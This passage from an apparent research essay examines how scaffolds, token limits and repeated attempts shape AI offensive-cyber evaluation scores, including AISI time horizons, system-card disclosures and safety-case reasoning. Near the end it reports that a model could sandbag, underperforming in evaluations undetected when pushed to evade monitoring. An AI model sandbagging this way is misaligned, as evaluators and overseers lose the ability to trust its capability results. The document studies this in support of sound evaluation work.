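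The tasks should be private, and the plain agent should solve some but not all of them. Sixty tasks, split between CTF tasks and cyber ranges, would be reasonable. Both kinds are necessary because a scaffold may suit one and not the other. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of safety tests, found that the scaffold's average effect was negligible but that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was 3.2 times as large. Every scaffold must also be tested on both kinds. As *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains, if a scaffold is tested on only one benchmark, its general effect can't be separated from its fit with that benchmark.

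With five attempts per task, the experiment needs 6 × 4 × 60 × 5 = 7,200 attempts, each of which could use up to 50 million tokens. If the agent gets no information about its budget, the evaluator can also calculate the scores at 2 million and 10 million tokens from the token count at each success. The experiment would cost around $72,000 at the average of about $10 per attempt that AISI reported for its CTF tasks, and probably more with long cyber-range attacks.

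To compare the plain agent with one richer scaffold, let R be 0 for the plain agent and 1 for the richer scaffold, and let G be 0, 1 or 2 for the model's generation. The analysis would then fit

log(odds of success) = task effect + model effect + cR + dRG

The richer scaffold multiplies the odds of success by e^c for the oldest generation and by e^(c + 2d) for the newest. If the shrinking-gain claim is right, d should be negative. Comparing gains in percentage points could mislead, because they can shrink even when d is zero. If the scaffold tripled the odds for every generation, the gain would fall from 23 points for a model that starts at 20% to 6 points for one that starts at 90%.

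The sample should be large enough to detect a substantial change. Suppose the odds ratio falls from 3 for the oldest model to 1.5 for the newest, a drop of 0.69 in its logarithm. With 300 independent attempts per combination and success rates near 50%, the standard error of that drop is about 0.23. With one attempt at each of Cybench's 40 tasks, it would be 0.63, too large to distinguish the change from noise. Attempts at the same task aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger. Six models is also a small sample, and Starace's GAIA results suggest that a model's developer can matter more than its capability, so a convincing decline would have to appear in both model families.

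After reviewing the transcripts for faults and cheating, the evaluator should estimate d separately at each budget. If d is negative at 2 million tokens but near zero at 50 million, the small budget is the likely cause of the apparent shrinkage. If d is still negative at 50 million, the tested scaffolds do add less to newer models, although a better, untested scaffold might add more.

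## Whether published cyber scores are near the ceiling

People who agree on the result of every experiment so far can still disagree about whether published hacking scores are close to the best the models can do, because they may expect different scores with the scaffolds and limits that evaluators didn't try.

### The case that plain agents are good enough

On XBOW, plain Codex came within about 3 to 10 points of the specialised systems, and security prompts didn't raise its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke into some simulated networks with only a command line, whereas most earlier successes had required the Incalmo toolkit. Developers build coding agents as finished products and can train their models to work in them, so an evaluator who uses one starts with a good general scaffold. If years of specialised design add so little to a general scaffold, an undiscovered design probably wouldn't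 add much either.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at RAND, a research institute, that reused the CTF tasks from an earlier study with human participants. Those participants had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, but almost never solved the harder tasks. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

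To get from this evidence to the claim that a particular published score is near the ceiling, one needs four premises.

| Premise | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The tasks leave room for a better scaffold to show its value | Claude Code solved all of RAND's tasks, so no scaffold could have solved more |
| At least one tested scaffold is close to the best feasible one | XBOW tasks take one to three steps; on a live university network, ARTEMIS found more than Codex did |
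| The limits that the scaffolds share don't hold them back | AISI's models solved some tasks only above 10 million tokens |
| The published score came from an equally good scaffold | With GPT-5.2, a basic command-line agent scored 26 points less than Codex |

The last premise is easy to miss because "plain agent" can mean either a finished coding product or a much cruder loop. Evidence that Codex is hard to beat doesn't show that a score from a cruder loop is near the ceiling.

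RAND's result also fits the opposite view. Between the two studies, the models improved and the set-up changed from a person typing into a chatbot to an agent running its own commands. The results don't show how much each change contributed, but the earlier study would have been a poor guide to what agents could do. The new successes also weren't all independent, because one model used progress that another model had left on the target.

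### The case that weak scaffolds hold scores down

When several scaffolds get similar scores, a different scaffold might still score higher, and so might the same scaffolds with looser limits on attempts or spending. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), loosening those limits more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. The model scored 28.9% with one attempt and the public leaderboard's limit of $2 per flaw, and 66.7% with thirty attempts and no spending limit.

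Thirty attempts cost about $45 per task. Even without the limit, the average attempt cost about $1.50, which is less than $2, so repetition probably explains most of the gain. Repetition helped even more with the search for previously unknown flaws. The share of projects in which the model found one rose from 5% to over 33%.

Some companies claim to have gone well beyond published results. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, says that its agents surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, which he credits to additional training and human expertise. This is weak evidence about scaffolds alone, because Slater has a commercial interest in the claim and additional training changes the model as well as the scaffold.

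The weak-scaffold argument applies to every score, because a better scaffold is always conceivable, even for a model that can barely hack. To show that a score is far too low, one needs evidence that a feasible change would raise it substantially, and sometimes the evidence suggests that it would not. Doubling the token budget hardly helped the weak models in the government institutes' joint exercise, and Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on AISI's simulated corporate network.

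The same score can be too low for one reason and too high for another. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges and no planted route for the attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI noted that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. But a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. A perfect scaffold would correct the underestimate, but not the overestimate that comes from these easier conditions.

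### A time horizon measured under a tight budget

Readers can judge these possibilities only if evaluators disclose how they ran their tests. AISI is unusually frank about this in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It reports that Sonnet 4.5 has what it calls a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human that long.

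AISI used a simple agent scaffold with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do. The fixed limit makes results comparable over time, and without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though each takes experts at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

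AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens makes agents fail some tasks they could otherwise solve, so even an easy set of tasks can show differences between models. This is a sensible way to compare models, but the resulting horizon isn't an estimate of the longest attack a model could carry out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times AISI's limit, so it would probably have failed under that limit.

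### Two system cards

Developers describe a new model's abilities and safeguards in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) both include ExploitBench. This benchmark gives an agent 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and awards credit for 16 stages of progress towards a working exploit. The table compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclose about some of their tests.

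| Test | Scaffold | Limit per attempt | Attempts | Tools | Described as a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, time horizons | Simple agent | 2.5 million tokens | Several, number not stated | Not stated | Yes, in substance: it "understates" the models |
| OpenAI, Astra on ExploitBench | Not named | Not stated | 5 per flaw | Source code, patch and debugging tools | Yes |
| OpenAI, Astra on a browser and an operating system | Codex, with up to 64 subagents | Not stated | Not stated | Web access, debuggers and disassemblers | Yes |
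| Anthropic, Opus 5 on ExploitBench | The benchmark's own, with and without a prompt to keep trying | 300 turns and 12 hours | 5 per flaw | The benchmark's standard set | No |
| AISI, Opus 5 on cyber ranges | Not stated | 100 million tokens | 10 on the corporate network | Not stated | In part: higher limits would probably help |

OpenAI says the results of all the capability tests it uses to assess severe risks are lower bounds, because longer runs, further prompting or fine-tuning, or a different scaffold could bring out more capability. This warning is useful, but it doesn't help a reader estimate how much more, and it covers tests with very different amounts of room for improvement.

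Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, so the benchmark can't measure the limit of its ability. OpenAI suspects that knowledge of old flaws inflated the score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and exploited that instead. When OpenAI substituted flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory can't account for all of its ability.

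The browser and operating-system tests come closer to what a determined attacker might do. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no technical ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working browser exploit, so an evaluator who stopped it after a day would have recorded a failure. The exploit worked on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

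Anthropic says it tested Opus 5 on ExploitBench without a custom scaffold designed to improve scores. This makes the result easier to compare with other models' results but doesn't show what Opus 5 could do with a better scaffold. Anthropic did test one simple improvement, which was to prompt the model to keep trying if it stopped early without a complete exploit. The average number of stages reached rose from 9.62 to 10.14 of 16, or about 3 percentage points. A small gain is what we would expect if published scores are near the ceiling, but this one comes from a single added prompt.

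Disclosure is much worse in academic research. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Of the full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% state whether reasoning was switched on. The tested models were also behind the best available at the time, by a median of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

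That figure depends heavily on estimated dates, because few papers say when they ran their tests. Among the 746 usable papers that do, the median gap was 3.52 points, although authors who report dates may be quicker to test new models. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any evaluations, so they can't say how much scores would have risen with better scaffolds. Their audit also doesn't cover the assessments in the table, which are run around the time of each model's release. For those assessments, an outdated model is a much smaller problem than an undisclosed or restrictive scaffold.

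### Ranking models

How much scaffold error matters depends on what the score is used for. If a weak scaffold lowers model A's score by *a* points and model B's by *b* points, A's measured lead differs from its true lead by *a* − *b*. An error of any size leaves their ranking unchanged if it lowers both scores equally.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. A scaffold that helped GPT-5.5 just 3 points more than Mythos Preview could explain the gap between them. The choice of scaffold is much less likely to explain GPT-5.5's 23-point lead over Opus 4.7, but it could. In Starace's GAIA study, which didn't involve hacking, one structured scaffold helped Opus 4.7 by up to 26 points more than it helped GPT-5.5.

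Rankings that combine different developers' results are riskier. Both system cards include CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from Irregular. Irregular tested Astra on ten of them and found an average success rate of 59%, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 on nine and reported 33.7%. Both cards also include results from ExploitGym, in which agents try to turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI limited tokens but not time, while Anthropic set a time limit of either two or six hours. Astra may well be better at hacking, but the different set-ups could explain part of any gap between the scores.

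Testing all models in one scaffold doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in an AISI comparison, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI hadn't tuned its tests for the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. The true gap could be shorter, which would leave defenders less time to prepare.

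### Tracking a trend

For the most advanced models AISI tested, the horizon at a 2.5-million-token limit is about a seventh of the horizon at 50 million tokens. If the limit had shortened every earlier model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would still be correct, even though every horizon would be far too short.

But newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so the fraction measured under the lower limit is probably shrinking. If it halves every T months, then

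1 / measured doubling time = 1 / doubling time at the higher limit − 1 / T

In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months under the lower limit. AISI also found that the horizon grew about 60% faster over a year at the higher limit. If that difference applied to the February estimate, the doubling time at the higher limit would be 2.9 months, and the measured fraction would halve about every 8 months. The horizon would grow 17-fold in a year rather than 6-fold. This comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different periods, but it shows how a fixed limit can make results comparable and still understate the speed of progress.

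The trend is uncertain for other reasons too. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Its February estimate is shorter and stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done substantially better than that estimate predicted, and AISI has too few long tasks to measure how far above the trend they are. A better scaffold wouldn't help, since it would only make the models solve more of the same tasks. AISI needs harder tasks, which it says it is developing.

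### Ruling out a dangerous capability

Scaffold error does the most harm when someone uses a low score as evidence of safety, because a model that fails with one scaffold might succeed with a better one. OpenAI could still conclude from Astra's exploits that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, because a better scaffold could only have strengthened that conclusion. When AISI tested Opus 5, it judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks, but drew no strong conclusion from its failure to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system.

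Developers do sometimes need to rule a capability out. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, places the model above an "alert threshold" for hacking but below Google's critical capability level. *Safety case template for frontier AI* sets out the steps that would justify such a conclusion:

1. Identify the easiest ways in which the model could cause serious harm, such as helping a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure.
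2. Choose test tasks that stand in for each of these, such as CTF tasks on finding and exploiting flaws.
3. Set a threshold by measuring people, for instance the score of a cybersecurity apprentice without help from the model.
4. Show that the model, or a non-expert using it, stays below the threshold.
5. Show that the evaluators didn't under-elicit the model.

The scaffold matters mainly in the last step. How hard evaluators must try depends on the attacker they have in mind. An unmodified coding agent may be a fair test of what a novice could do, since RAND's results suggest that installing one is the main obstacle left. Under the template, evaluators who want to rule out help for a sophisticated group should use the best known prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and improve them over several rounds on practice tasks. Ideally, they should stop only when no known method would predictably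 bring a large improvement. The list of methods omits larger token budgets and repeated attempts, which later results suggest it should include.

The template also covers the possibility that attackers have tools or data the evaluators lack. Some groups keep their scaffolds secret, and a government may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train on. The template's solution is to set the threshold conservatively, so that a moderate improvement wouldn't make the model dangerous.

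Odds ratios help show how large that margin is. If the measured score is P and the threshold is T, the conclusion survives any scaffold that multiplies the odds of success by less than

[T / (1 − T)] / [P / (1 − P)]

A measured score of 20% reaches a threshold of 50% when the odds of success are multiplied by 4. PentestGPT V2's components multiplied a basic agent's odds by 4.8, so a score of 20% from such an agent wouldn't be low enough. PentestGPT V2's average odds were only 1.2 times those of Codex, so the same score from Codex would leave a comfortable margin for that kind of change. It wouldn't leave enough for going from one capped attempt to thirty uncapped ones, which multiplied Sonnet 4.5's odds on CyberGym by 4.9. The evaluator therefore has to allow as many attempts as the attacker could make, and set the threshold with that in mind.

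A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The template, written in 2024, says the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra did this in its hacking tests, but a transcript of an honest-looking failure is now weaker evidence of inability than it was in 2024. The template recommends fine-tuning the model on successful solutions as a further check, since a model would find it hard to hide an ability during that training.

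### When a near-ceiling claim would be justified

Nobody can test every scaffold, so saying that a score is near the ceiling can only mean that known methods are unlikely to raise it much. Four findings together would justify that claim.

If a published score is near the ceiling, diverse scaffolds should reach similar scores. Agreement among three versions of ReAct with different prompts would be weak evidence. A convincing set would include the developer's own coding agent, a specialised system and an agent with high-level tools like Incalmo's, since these differ in memory, organisation and how much work they leave to the model. It should also include a scaffold tuned by people trying to win, as in Palisade's tournaments.

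A score near the ceiling should have stopped rising with the token budget, over enough attempts to detect a rise. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds between 50 million and 100 million tokens, the chance of success in that interval is probably below 1%. With ten attempts, the number AISI often makes on a cyber range, no successes would be compatible with a chance of up to about 26%. The evaluator should separately check whether more attempts raise the score, because a model that no longer benefits from longer runs may still benefit from new ones.

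The tasks should be hard enough that the measured score can still rise, and should include some that the model solves only occasionally. Otherwise, different scaffolds will get similar scores and larger budgets will stop raising them simply because the agents have run out of solvable tasks.

Finally, the transcripts of failed attempts should show no fixable faults, because an agent stuck repeating one command also produces a flat budget curve.

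None of the results in the table of disclosures meets all four conditions. AISI's time horizons come from one simple scaffold with a limit that is known to lower them. Astra's ExploitBench score has no room to rise. Opus 5's score on it has plenty of room, but it rose with the only scaffold change that Anthropic reports. On the cyber ranges, AISI expects higher token limits to improve results.

Sonnet 4.5's result on AISI's corporate network comes closer, because its score levelled off with much of the attack unfinished. But those runs used only one type of scaffold. The obvious next test is to give the model a toolkit like Incalmo, which greatly helped weaker models on other simulated networks.
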